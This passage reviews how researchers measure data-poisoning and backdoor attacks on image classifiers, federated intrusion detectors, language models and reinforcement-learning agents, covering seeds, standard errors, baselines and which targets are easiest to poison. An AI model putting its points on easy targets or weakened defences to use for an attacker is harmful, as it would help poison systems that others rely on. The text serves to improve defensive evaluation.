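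Earlier papers often tested a fixed pair of classes, such as birds and dogs. Geiping and colleagues thought this could misstate the overall success rate, because some pairs and some images are much easier to poison than others. Choosing settings at random avoids that bias, but ten is a small sample. Three of their ten CIFAR-10 targets were cars, and none was a bird, deer, horse or ship.

The uncertainty of the final mean has two parts. Suppose that setting i would succeed in a share pᵢ of all possible retrainings. These shares vary between settings, with variance σ_B². Within a setting, one training has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and σ_W² is the average of this over settings. With m retrainings, the average for one setting varies around the overall rate with variance σ_B² + σ_W²/m. Averaging n independent settings divides this by n:

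Var(mean) = σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nm)

More retraining reduces only the second term, so how much it helps depends on the two variances. A reader can estimate both from the published result for a weaker version of the attack, which had an ASR of 32.50% with a standard error of 12.27 points. The ASR gives the total variance of single outcomes, about 0.325 × 0.675 = 0.22, and the standard error shows how much the ten averages differed. With corrections for the small sample, σ_B² is about 0.16 and σ_W² is about 0.08. The table shows the standard errors these values imply for different designs.

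| Settings (n) | Retrainings of each (m) | Models trained | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.5 points |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 13.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12.7 points |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 5.5 points |

The published 12.27 is slightly below the table's 13.0, mainly because Geiping and colleagues appear to have divided by ten, whereas the usual sample formula divides by nine. Fifteen settings with one model each would give as precise an estimate as ten settings with unlimited retraining, since 0.24/15 equals 0.16/10.

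Each new setting also needs new poison, which can take a lot of computation. If making the poison for one setting takes as much computation as c trainings, the most efficient number of retrainings per setting is √(c × σ_W²/σ_B²). Geiping and colleagues estimated that making their poison took about as much computation as one epoch (one pass through the training data). They trained each model for 40 epochs, so one model per setting would have been more efficient. By their count, an older attack called MetaPoison took the equivalent of 8,893 epochs. With the same variances, about ten retrainings per setting would be best for that attack.

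Retraining does help an evaluator tell whether the attack always works on a third of targets or works a third of the time on every target. One model per setting isn't enough to distinguish the two. The variances above suggest something closer to the first case.

The same set of experiments also produced an ASR of 100% with a standard error of zero. All 80 models gave the attacker's label, but they came from only ten settings. Even if the true average were 74%, an attack tested on one model from each of ten settings would succeed on all ten in about 5% of experiments.

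### One hundred batches of poison

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) set a higher standard by proposing a common benchmark for attacks on image classifiers. Most of its tests use 100 batches of poison, each with its own randomly chosen target and training images, and every attack is tested on the same 100 choices. With one model per batch, the binomial standard error is at most 5 percentage points. This error covers both the variance between targets (σ_B²) and the variance between trainings (σ_W²), because the variance of a single outcome is their sum. When an attack has fewer than five successes or five failures, the paper reports the maximum of 5 points, so it never reports a standard error of zero.

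They first reproduced four earlier attacks under roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks have no trigger and two are backdoors. In the last two columns of the table, 1% of the training images are poisoned.

| Attack | Original conditions | ResNet-18 as the model | Common training methods | 500 images, 5 poisoned | 50,000 images, 500 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
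| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 51% | 46% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 12% | 100% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 1% | 6% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 18% | 11% | 26% | 53% |

The convex polytope attack already used ResNet-18, so its second figure repeats the first. "Common training methods" means rescaled pixel values, random crops and flips of the training images, and the SGD optimiser. With these methods, the main text gives 19.09% for the convex polytope attack and the appendix gives 12.00%, both far below 88%.

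The convex polytope attack was the strongest of the four with a dataset of 500 images and the weakest with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor went from weakest to strongest. The published standard errors imply only about 50 trials for three of the four attacks in these columns, but differences of over 70 points are far too large to be chance. The percentage of images poisoned therefore doesn't describe an attacker's budget well enough to compare studies. Neither does the number of poisoned images, since the convex polytope attack became weaker as that number rose from 5 to 500. Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share may not apply to these attacks.

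The benchmark also limits how much the attacker may change each pixel. Geiping and colleagues reached 90% on ResNet-18 in their own tests, with a limit twice as large. Under the benchmark's limit, the basic version of their attack reached 45% on ResNet-18 and, on two other common designs, 36% (MobileNetV2) and 8% (VGG11). The other five attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested averaged below 3% when models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

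Some of the benchmark's standard errors are probably too small. When testing attacks on model designs the attacker had not seen, Schwarzschild and colleagues used each batch of poison on two models. For one ASR of 7.0%, they give a standard error of 1.80 points, which is correct for 200 independent trials. But the 200 trials used only 100 batches, and if the two models for each batch always agreed, the standard error would be 2.55 points.

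Attacks have become stronger since then, but some papers still run few trials. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing poison from training data, follows the benchmark but uses only 20 batches per test. Without a defence, the attack from *Witches' Brew* succeeded in 75% of batches at the benchmark's pixel limit, with a standard error of 9.7 percentage points, and in 95% and 100% at larger limits. Several defended models have an ASR of 0%, which would be unsurprising with 20 batches even if the true rate were 10%. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and calls for shared datasets and measures.

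### Predicting which targets are easy

If most of the variation lies between targets, an evaluator would want to know in advance which ones are easy to attack. *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), first posted that September, addresses this question. Its revision, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the results to criticise how researchers evaluate attacks.

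Their main predictor needs only clean training. They train M models on clean data and check after each of N epochs whether the model labels the target correctly:

EPA = (1/MN) Σ Σ 1[model m labels the target correctly after epoch n]

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) measures how often models classify an image correctly over the course of training. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 models and 40 epochs, so each image's score averages 4,000 checks. An image that models learn early and keep getting right has an EPA near 1. The researchers expected such images to be hard to poison, since the poison has to overcome a stable correct prediction. A second version of the score counts the most frequent label instead of the true one, so it also works for unlabelled images.

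They first used the method from *Witches' Brew* to attack 100 aeroplane images, once for each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight models per attack. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 78.94%, but few attacks were close to that average. In 58.67% of the 900 attacks, all eight models gave the attacker's label, and in 17.44%, three or fewer did.

For each of the ten classes, they then compared the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, which took 72,000 attacks in total. Among aeroplanes, the ASR was 47.28% for high-EPA images and 93.83% for low-EPA images. Three pictures of cars show the same pattern, with EPAs of 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275 and ASRs of 22%, 90% and 99% respectively.

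Clean models often mislabel low-EPA images, so some of these attacks may have needed no poison. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and attacker's class because a clean model already gave the attacker's label. Because each image gets only one label, a clean model assigns the nine wrong classes at an average rate of at most 11.1%. The poison therefore accounts for at least 82.7 points of the 93.83% success rate on easy aeroplanes, and for most of the gap between easy and hard images.

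EPA is less useful for images whose scores are not extreme. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with ASR was only −0.144, explaining about 2% of the variance. For another attack, bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.511, explaining 26%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, ranking images by EPA sometimes gave the wrong order. In one test, the ASR was 66% for high-EPA images, 84% for middling ones and 25% for low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had not learned these classes well enough for their training history to be informative.

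Xu and colleagues also report that a clean model's final confidence in the correct label does not predict difficulty. Their test was narrow because they kept only low-EPA images on which that confidence exceeded 98%. The result shows that EPA can separate images that all look safe at the end of training, but final confidence might still predict difficulty across the full range.

The amount of poison affects how much the ASR differs between hard and easy images. With 1% poison, the ASR for dogs was 96% on hard images and 99% on easy ones, so a test at that level would suggest that all dogs are about equally vulnerable. With 0.1% poison, the rates were 26% and 66%. In another test, hard images with 5% poison had an ASR of 72.5%, about the same as the 70.0% for easy images with 0.1% poison.

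The attack's success also depends on which class the attacker wants the model to output. Averaged over 100 ship images, the ASR was 67% for the hardest class to induce and 93% for the easiest. To predict this difference, Xu and colleagues calculate how far a clean model's weights must move in one step for the model to output the attacker's label. The distance was larger for the harder class in eight of the ten cases they compared. They attribute the exceptions to cats and dogs, for which the two classes were almost equally difficult, but the prediction also failed for horses, where the ASRs were 69% and 87%.

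### Whether to report the average or the hardest cases

Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report the ASR on the hardest images, since security is about worst cases and an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. This is a good test of whether an attack can succeed on any image the attacker chooses. Selecting the images by EPA, rather than by lowest measured ASR, also avoids a bias. Some images would have a low measured ASR only because of chance in the eight trainings, so selecting by it would make the reported rate too low.

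The average attack success rate (ASR) is useful when the attacker can't choose the target. Geiping and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify their own suitcase as safe and can't swap it for an easier target. If the suitcase is about as hard to target as a randomly chosen test image, the average ASR is the attacker's chance of success.

For a defender, the worst case is the easiest image to poison. An attacker who only needs some aeroplane to be misclassified would choose one with a low EPA and succeed about 94% of the time. Reporting only the 47% for hard images would make the classifier look much safer against this attacker than it is. Xu and colleagues advise defenders to protect the low-EPA images first. Publishing the average with the rates for easy and hard images serves all these purposes, and the main extra work is the clean training needed to rank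 the images.

### When poison replaces clean data

In these targeted attacks, the poisoned images replace clean ones. Xu and colleagues note that replacing images makes an attack easier than adding poison to an intact dataset, because less clean data remains. When only 1% of the data is poisoned, the lost clean data should have little effect on overall accuracy. Other attacks alter most of the training set, and the loss of clean data can then do more damage than the poison.

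In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied an attack that makes small changes to images so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary pictures. Such images, called "unlearnable examples", could discourage companies from using people's photographs without permission. The researchers left part of CIFAR-10 clean, poisoned the rest, and trained ResNet-18 models with and without the poisoned part. A model trained on the whole dataset without poison was 93.62% accurate.

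| Share left clean | Accuracy, clean part only | Accuracy, clean part plus poison | Change from clean part only | Change from fully clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90.84% | 87.63% | −3.21 points | −5.99 points |
| 20% | 87.90% | 83.28% | −4.62 points | −10.34 points |
| 10% | 81.01% | 76.13% | −4.88 points | −17.49 points |
| 5% | 74.97% | 62.69% | −12.28 points | −30.93 points |

With 5% of the images left clean, the model trained on all the data was 31 points less accurate than the fully clean model. About 19 of those points come from having only 2,500 clean images, and 12 from adding the poison. The paper's text gives the loss from adding the poison as about 9%, which doesn't match the table.

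The fully clean baseline can be misleading, as another poison in the same experiment shows. With 5% of the data left clean, the poison labelled "Error-Max" gave an accuracy of 76.48%, which is 17 points below the fully clean model but 1.5 points above the model trained on the clean part alone. Adding these poisoned images did no measurable harm and may have helped slightly.

The baseline needs the same training procedure as the poisoned model. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 from scratch on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and their ten models averaged 59.71%. This is 15 points below the 74.97% in the table, and that gap is larger than the effect of the poison. The two teams used different learning-rate schedules, among other differences. With the 59.71% average as the clean baseline, the poison would have appeared to raise accuracy by three points.

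Models trained with the same procedure can still differ in training length. With 100 epochs and batches of 128 images, a model trained on 2,500 images gets about 2,000 weight updates, while one trained on all 50,000 gets about 39,000. An evaluator can separate the effect of training length from that of lost data by also training a model on the small clean set for 39,000 updates. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) controls for training length with a language model. After 3,864 steps on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, the model showed the persona that the poison taught in 77.3% of cases. With 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples and the same number of steps, the rate was 7.7%, so training for that long was not enough by itself to produce the behaviour.

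Work on unlearnable examples now commonly compares a model trained on all the data, including the poisoned part, with one trained on the clean part alone. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) trains both models for every share of poison it tests. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), adding the poisoned images mostly changed accuracy only a little, and often raised it. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a much larger effect, with accuracy falling from 91.16% for the clean half of the data alone to 69.68% after adding the poisoned half. This is a drop of 21.5 percentage points, which the paper gives as over 30% because it measures the difference relative to the lower figure.

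The fully clean baseline is still useful because it shows the total damage when an attacker replaces good data. The smaller baseline shows whether the poisoned images are worse than having no images in their place. If the attacker only adds data, the two baselines are the same.

Tests of defences that delete suspected poison also need a matched baseline. In one test by Han and colleagues, undefended models had 94.9% accuracy and a 95% ASR. The Deep k-NN defence deleted about 225 of the 50,000 training images, including only 39 of the 500 poisoned ones. Accuracy then fell to 90.1% and the ASR to 10%. Deleting 0.5% of the images can hardly explain a fall of almost five points in accuracy, and it would be surprising if the attack failed with 461 poisoned images still in place. The defended models were probably trained differently in some other way, which could also explain much of the fall in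 ASR. Han and colleagues could check this by deleting 225 images at random and training exactly as they trained the defended models.

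## Intrusion detection: how three seeds misled and six corrected

Repeating an experiment with only a few seeds can still mislead. For *When Does Trust Help?*, a comparison of defences for federated learning, Tusar and Sazid ran a pilot with three seeds and then ran six. In one test, the average attack success rate (ASR) under their own defence rose from 0.36 to 0.48. On another dataset, the pilot showed a large, statistically significant advantage over a rival defence, but the advantage was not significant with six seeds.

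The systems in the study detect network intrusions by labelling traffic as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. Ten simulated clients train a small neural network together, and up to two of them are malicious in the main setting. The malicious clients send reversed updates that damage the model. They also poison it so that it labels attack traffic as benign when the traffic carries a trigger, which is a fixed amount added to some of its features. The three datasets are CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (13 classes), NF-ToN-IoT (7 classes) and NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 (10 classes).

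The undefended system averages the clients' updates. FLTrust, an older defence, gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. Tusar and Sazid's defence, RepGuard, also looks at how each client's model represents the trusted data internally.

### What the extra seeds changed

The rise from 0.36 to 0.48 occurred in a test where the clients' data differed greatly. If the six seeds include the three from the pilot, the new ones averaged 0.60. This gap is unsurprising because an average of three seeds has a standard error of 0.18 in this test. RepGuard's ASR had a standard deviation of 0.31 between seeds, the highest among the study's more demanding tests.

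On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, the final averages were 0.400 for the variant RepGuard+ and 0.586 for FLTrust. If the two defences were equally good, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.20 (the p-value). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.51 for FLTrust's average minus RepGuard+'s. The results from six seeds therefore no longer provide evidence of a gap, but they don't rule one out.

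Results from three seeds can also be misleading outside security. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a study of a statistical resampling method, compared results from three seeds with results from 100. Several patterns in the three seeds vanished or reversed. In one case, a method did slightly better on the first seed but worse over all 100 (p = 0.0005).

### Two tests on the same six pairs

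In the test with very different clients, RepGuard's ASR averaged 0.48 and FLTrust's 0.86. Both defences ran with the same six seeds, so Tusar and Sazid could test the six differences between paired results. A paired t-test gave p = 0.008 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.06. Only the t-test result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

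t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average of the n differences and s is their standard deviation. With six pairs, a p-value of 0.008 corresponds to a t of about 4.3. Since d̄ is 0.38, s must be about 0.22, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.15 to 0.61.

The Wilcoxon test uses less information. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive and of the negative ones. The smaller sum is the test statistic. These invented differences would give both of the published p-values:

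| Seed | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust's ASR minus RepGuard's | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Rank by size | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Only seed C favours FLTrust, and its difference has rank 1, so the smaller rank sum is 1. If the defences were equally good, all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of positive and negative differences would be equally likely. Four of them are at least as one-sided as the observed pattern: all positive, all negative, and the two in which only the smallest difference has the opposite sign from the rest. The p-value is therefore 4/64, or 0.0625.

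If seed C had given +0.02, all six signs would agree and the Wilcoxon p-value would be 2/64, or 0.031, the lowest that six pairs can produce. The t-test's p-value would change little, from 0.008 to 0.005. After 0.031 and 0.0625, the next possible Wilcoxon value is 0.094, so the published 0.06 must be 4/64. Five of the six real seeds therefore favoured RepGuard, and the exception was the smallest difference of the six. That is decent evidence for RepGuard, and the 0.06 makes it look weaker mainly because six pairs allow so few possible p-values.

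The t-test has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the differences follow a normal distribution. That is doubtful for success rates, which can't exceed 1. In another test, the study reports an ASR of 0.950 ± 0.122 for the undefended system. With six runs and a ceiling of 1, almost the only way to get these figures is five runs at about 1.00 and one at about 0.70. Those values don't look normally distributed, and listing all six would have been more informative than giving their average and standard deviation.

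With three pairs, the smallest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, so the significant gap in the pilot can't have come from this test and presumably came from the t-test. The result of a t-test on three pairs is significant when the average difference is at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences. Three differences that happen to be close together can meet that condition even if the results would vary widely over more seeds.

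### Many comparisons on few seeds

At a threshold of 0.05, an average of one in twenty comparisons will appear significant when there is no real difference. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Tusar and Sazid compared RepGuard with FLTrust at four degrees of difference between clients and with four numbers of malicious clients, for eight comparisons in total. If 0.008 is the smallest of the eight p-values, it becomes 0.064 after correction, and none of the comparisons is significant.

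RepGuard had the lower average ASR in all eight tests. This is stronger evidence of a real advantage than any single p-value, although the eight results are not independent if the tests reused the same six seeds. The size of the advantage is less certain. As the clients' data became more alike, RepGuard's ASR went from 0.48 to 0.64, then 0.58, then 0.94, and the dip to 0.58 could easily be chance.

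When a study makes many comparisons, the Wilcoxon test soon becomes useless with few seeds. da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *GraphNetz*, a benchmark for neural networks that work on graphs, calculate that with five seeds and six comparisons, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.375. With ten seeds it is 0.0117, and in their demonstration the t-test and the Wilcoxon test then agreed on all 18 comparisons across three datasets. The same arithmetic gives the limits for other numbers of seeds:

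| Paired seeds | Smallest two-sided Wilcoxon p-value | Most comparisons at which it can stay below 0.05 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | none |
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 25 |

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses seven seeds for a family of 24 comparisons, so none of them could reach significance under Holm's correction, however large the effect. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) sensibly reports averages with their spread and makes no claim about significance where it has only five seeds or two.

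### Choosing the number of seeds

Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with five seeds found no significant difference between a new method and its competitors, but with fifteen seeds the p-value was below 0.002 against each of them. In a simulation based on the noise in the first five seeds, where the competitors' worst results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, the test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

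*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the number in advance, from a pilot of about ten seeds. The evaluator estimates s, the standard deviation of the paired differences, and decides on Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the 0.05 threshold, the standard approximation is

n ≈ (2.8 × s/Δ)²

The p-value of 0.20 on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 implies an s of about 0.31. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 on that dataset would take about 19 seeds, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 75. When the formula gives fewer than about ten seeds, its answer is too low, and the evaluator should add two or three.

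A pilot of three seeds is too small for this purpose. If the differences are normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three seeds. With ten seeds, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

Adding seeds after seeing the first results also raises the false alarm rate. An evaluator who tests at three seeds and again at six, and accepts significance at either point, has a false alarm rate between 5% and 10%. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, 2023) proposes a test that accounts for adding runs in stages and comparing several methods at once. Tusar and Sazid avoided most of the problem by running six seeds for every configuration and dropping the pilot's conclusion when it did not hold up.

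### Low success rates from weak classifiers

More seeds don't help if the ASR itself is misleading. On NF-ToN-IoT, the undefended system had an ASR of 0.33 while every defended system was close to 1.0, which makes the defences look as though they tripled the attacker's success. Tusar and Sazid attribute the 0.33 to a weaker classifier. The reversed updates damage an undefended model, and a model that has learned little about network traffic may also have learned little about the trigger. If it labels triggered attack traffic as the wrong kind of attack, the attacker has failed, but the detector has still misclassified the traffic.

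This explanation is plausible, but the study reports clean scores on this dataset only for defended systems, so the undefended system's score is missing. A weak classifier can also still have a high ASR. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the undefended system had 73.9% accuracy, against 92.4% for RepGuard, and its ASR was 0.950.

On NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a weak classifier could even have raised the ASR, because about 96% of the traffic is benign and "benign" is the label the attacker wants. A model that labels all traffic benign would have an ASR of 100%, like the collapsed classifier in federated learning, but here it would also be about 96% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, would be 0.10. The undefended system had a balanced accuracy of 0.152 and an ASR of 0.999, so it may have been missing most attacks anyway.

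The trust-based defences raised balanced accuracy to between 0.23 and 0.28 and lowered the ASR to between 0.40 and 0.59. Some of that reduction may have come from the model recognising ordinary attacks again rather than from the defences blocking the backdoor. The within-run contrast would separate the two effects, but the study does not report how much untriggered attack traffic passes as benign. The study also has no clean-trained baseline. This matters most for the strongest triggers, which apparently move features by five standard deviations and might confuse any model.

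A defence can also achieve a low ASR by ruining the model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) therefore want a minimum level of clean performance alongside any limit on ASR in *TARE*, a study of the accuracy lost to backdoor defences. For intrusion detection, overall accuracy is a poor choice for that minimum because the useless model above would pass. It would fail a minimum set on balanced accuracy or on the detection rate for each kind of attack.

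### Defences that know too much

Tusar and Sazid list several errors that made defences look better than they were in earlier evaluations, including a previous version of their own. One was scaling the features using the whole dataset, which leaked information from the test data into training. Another was drawing the server's trusted data from the clients' records, which makes honest clients look more trustworthy than they would in practice. They now scale with training data only and keep the trusted data separate from the clients' records.

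In one version of RepGuard, the server has a third advantage, knowledge of the trigger. It adds the attacker's exact trigger to its trusted data and penalises clients whose models then classify that data as "benign". This lowered the average ASR from 0.49 to 0.12 (p = 0.016), and clean performance hardly changed. The standard deviation between seeds also fell, from 0.28 to 0.07. A real defender would seldom know the trigger, so 0.12 is the best case for this check, and 0.49 is closer to what RepGuard achieves in use.

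Even the 0.49 applies to only one trigger strength. With a trigger half as strong, the ASR was 0.10 under RepGuard, 0.23 under FLTrust and 0.40 without a defence. With a trigger at least twice as strong, all three ASRs were close to 1.0. Even without leakage, an evaluator who tested only weak triggers could report an excellent defence.

Tuning a defence on the test results has a similar effect. Xu, Xu and Zhu found that a benchmark sets the threshold for one defence, ANP, using attack success on the test set. ANP reduced an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 6.44 percentage points, up from 2.49, when the threshold was set by a rule that never used attack success.

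### Repeating only the last step

Repeated runs can also miss variation if they all start from the same trained model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, examine this in machine unlearning. Researchers in that field often train one model, run the unlearning step up to ten times with different seeds, and report the spread. If I models are trained and each goes through J unlearning runs, the variance of the overall average is

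σ²_train/I + σ²_unlearn/(IJ)

More unlearning runs reduce only the second term, as with retrainings in attacks on image classifiers. With one trained model, the spread between those runs doesn't measure the first term.

Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran every unlearning method ten times on each classifier. The table shows how much accuracy varied on the one narrow class that the model was supposed to forget. The standard deviations are square roots of the published average variances.

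| Unlearning method | Between training seeds | Between unlearning seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, deterministic version | 17.2 points | 0 |
| LFSSD, deterministic version | 6.6 points | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Random Labels | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |

The first two methods always give the same result from the same model. An evaluator who repeated SSD ten times on one model would see no variation and might conclude that it was stable. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating SSD's average result to within one point either way would require about 1,134 trained models. For Random Labels, they recommend about 56 models with five unlearning runs each, because the unlearning step contributes most of the variance there.

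They found the same problem in a simulation of search engines. Ten clients jointly train a program that ranks documents, learning from simulated clicks on MQ2007, a set of about 1,700 search queries. Training takes 1,000 rounds and unlearning another 1,000. In the clean simulation, all ten clients are honest. In the data-poisoning simulation, three of them always click on irrelevant documents and never on highly relevant ones. In a third simulation, three clients click honestly but send corrupted updates. With corrupted updates, ranking quality varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning run each than across ten unlearning runs from one training seed. This held for all three types of simulated user.

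Lanyon and colleagues show these results as graphs. They adapted code from *Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives scores for the three conditions before any unlearning. The score sums the quality of the rankings that users saw, giving more weight to early ones.

| Simulated users | All honest | Poisoned clicks | Corrupted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
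| Click on relevant documents only | 654.3 | 548.3 | 396.7 |
| Usually stop at a good result | 634.6 | 356.4 | 335.1 |
| Click on many documents | 631.9 | 305.8 | 381.4 |

Poisoned clicks lowered the score by 16% with the first type of user and by 52% with the third. Corrupted updates did more damage than poisoned clicks with the first two types and less with the third, so the ranking of the two attacks depends on how honest users behave. These figures are averages over five splits of the data, without a reported spread between seeds. The larger gaps are probably real, but the 21-point difference in the second row could be due to chance.

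Because malicious clients replace honest ones, the losses also include the effect of having only seven honest clients. Wang, Liu and Zuccon (2024), in *How to Forget Clients in Federated Online Learning to Rank?*, used a better baseline for this purpose, a system retrained without the malicious client. Tao and colleagues also retrained their systems, which should have learned from the same honest clients in all three of the first row's conditions, but the retrained systems scored 626.9, 603.3 and 488.4. The cumulative score probably includes rankings users saw before retraining began.

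Evaluators who poison only the fine-tuning of a language model face the same choice. Fine-tuning one pretrained model with ten seeds measures how much the attack's effect varies on that model. They would have to pretrain a second model with the same recipe to find out whether the attack works equally well on it, and few can afford to.

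## Reinforcement learning: when the clean baseline is itself noisy

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent observes the state of a simulated world, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over an episode, which is one full attempt at the task. The total reward in an episode is called the return.

An agent's choices determine what it sees next, so it largely produces its own training data. Two agents that differ only in their seed can soon be learning from different experiences, and one may master a task that the other never learns. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this variation with 100 runs per task. In their tests of ordinary supervised learning, such as image classification, the middle 90% of runs covered at most 5% of the possible range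 of scores. For PPO, a common algorithm for training agents, the middle 90% covered an average of 29% of the range across 21 simulated robot tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. An evaluator testing whether poison made agents worse at their task therefore has to compare two noisy groups of runs, one clean and one poisoned.

### Return without the trigger, actions with it

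In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an attack called Daze, which poisons agents through a tampered simulator. They compared it with earlier attacks on simulated robots and Atari games, using five training seeds and 100 episodes for each result. They also trained unpoisoned agents on every task.

The poisoned agents received two scores. The benign return is the average return in episodes without the trigger, so it measures clean performance. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the agent takes the attacker's chosen action in triggered states. In the games, the action has to match exactly. A robot's action is a list of numbers, and each has to be within 0.2 of the attacker's value.

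Neither score can replace the other. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) applied both to agents that learn by copying recorded actions. It found that poisoning 2.31% of the data raised the trigger's control over the agent from chance to about 100%, while the average reward stayed roughly level until most examples of the target action were poisoned.

The evaluator can't get a within-run contrast by subtracting one score from the other, because one is a return and the other a percentage. The contrast requires the share of untriggered states in which the agent takes the attacker's action. This share may be large. In one of Rathbun and colleagues' real-hardware tests, a robot carried a ball to a table, and the attacker wanted it to accelerate and turn. The robot accelerated all the time, so only the turning showed the trigger's effect. The paper gives no ASR for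 unpoisoned agents on any task. Most of Daze's ASRs are above 90%, so the backdoors are surely real, but the effect on benign return is harder to judge.

### Intervals from five agents

Rathbun and colleagues call an attack stealthy if poisoned agents perform about as well as unpoisoned ones. They report the average return and standard deviation (SD) for each group but no interval for the difference. If the SDs describe variation among five agents per group, the standard error of the difference is

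SE = √(s_P²/5 + s_C²/5)

where s_P and s_C are the SDs of the poisoned and clean groups. A 95% interval extends between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors to each side, depending on how unequal the two SDs are. For Pacman, the standard error is 130 points and the interval is −37 ± 305. The table gives this and four other cases. Half Cheetah is a simulated running robot, and in Intersection a wheeled robot has to cross a junction without hitting another. TrojDRL-C and SleeperNets-C are earlier attacks that the team adapted for robots.

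| Task and attack | Unpoisoned return (SD) | Poisoned return (SD) | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, Daze | 628.7 (236.5) | 591.8 (169.3) | −37 | −340 to +270 |
| Frogger, Daze | 380.4 (89.1) | 479.8 (88.1) | +99 | −30 to +230 |
| Half Cheetah, Daze | 1,736.3 (95.2) | 1,627.8 (100.0) | −109 | −250 to +30 |
| Half Cheetah, TrojDRL-C | 1,736.3 (95.2) | 604.4 (321.5) | −1,132 | −1,530 to −740 |
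| Intersection, SleeperNets-C | 238.4 (2.1) | 158.6 (137.7) | −80 | −250 to +90 |

Only TrojDRL-C on Half Cheetah shows clear harm. The poisoned agents lost about two-thirds of their return, far more than seed variance could explain. The Pacman result is compatible with anything from a loss of half the return to a gain of 40%, including no effect. In Frogger, the poisoned agents scored 26% higher than the unpoisoned ones, but the interval for this difference also includes zero.

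For Intersection, Rathbun and colleagues say that the drop in average return from 238.4 to 158.6 makes the attack easy to detect. Results from five agents per group don't establish that. The poisoned group's SD of 137.7 suggests that its agents did not all lose a similar amount. If the task allows negative returns, four agents at about 220 and one at about −88 would produce both the average and the SD. The evaluator would then need to test whether the poison makes agents fail more often. Even if the poison does nothing, a single failure among the ten agents has a 50% chance of falling in the poisoned group.

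These t-based intervals also assume that results are roughly normal, which is often wrong for agents. Tanaka and Mahmood tested the distributions of returns from PPO and another algorithm on 59 tasks, and about 68% departed significantly from normality. Some had two peaks, one for successful runs and one for failures. If 30% of runs fail, as in their pendulum task, two groups of five identically trained agents would have different numbers of failures 73% of the time.

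The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests bootstrap intervals for skewed results. A bootstrap repeatedly samples from the observed runs, so it can't include a kind of failure that none of them had. Here too, listing every result would show whether an average hides a failed agent.

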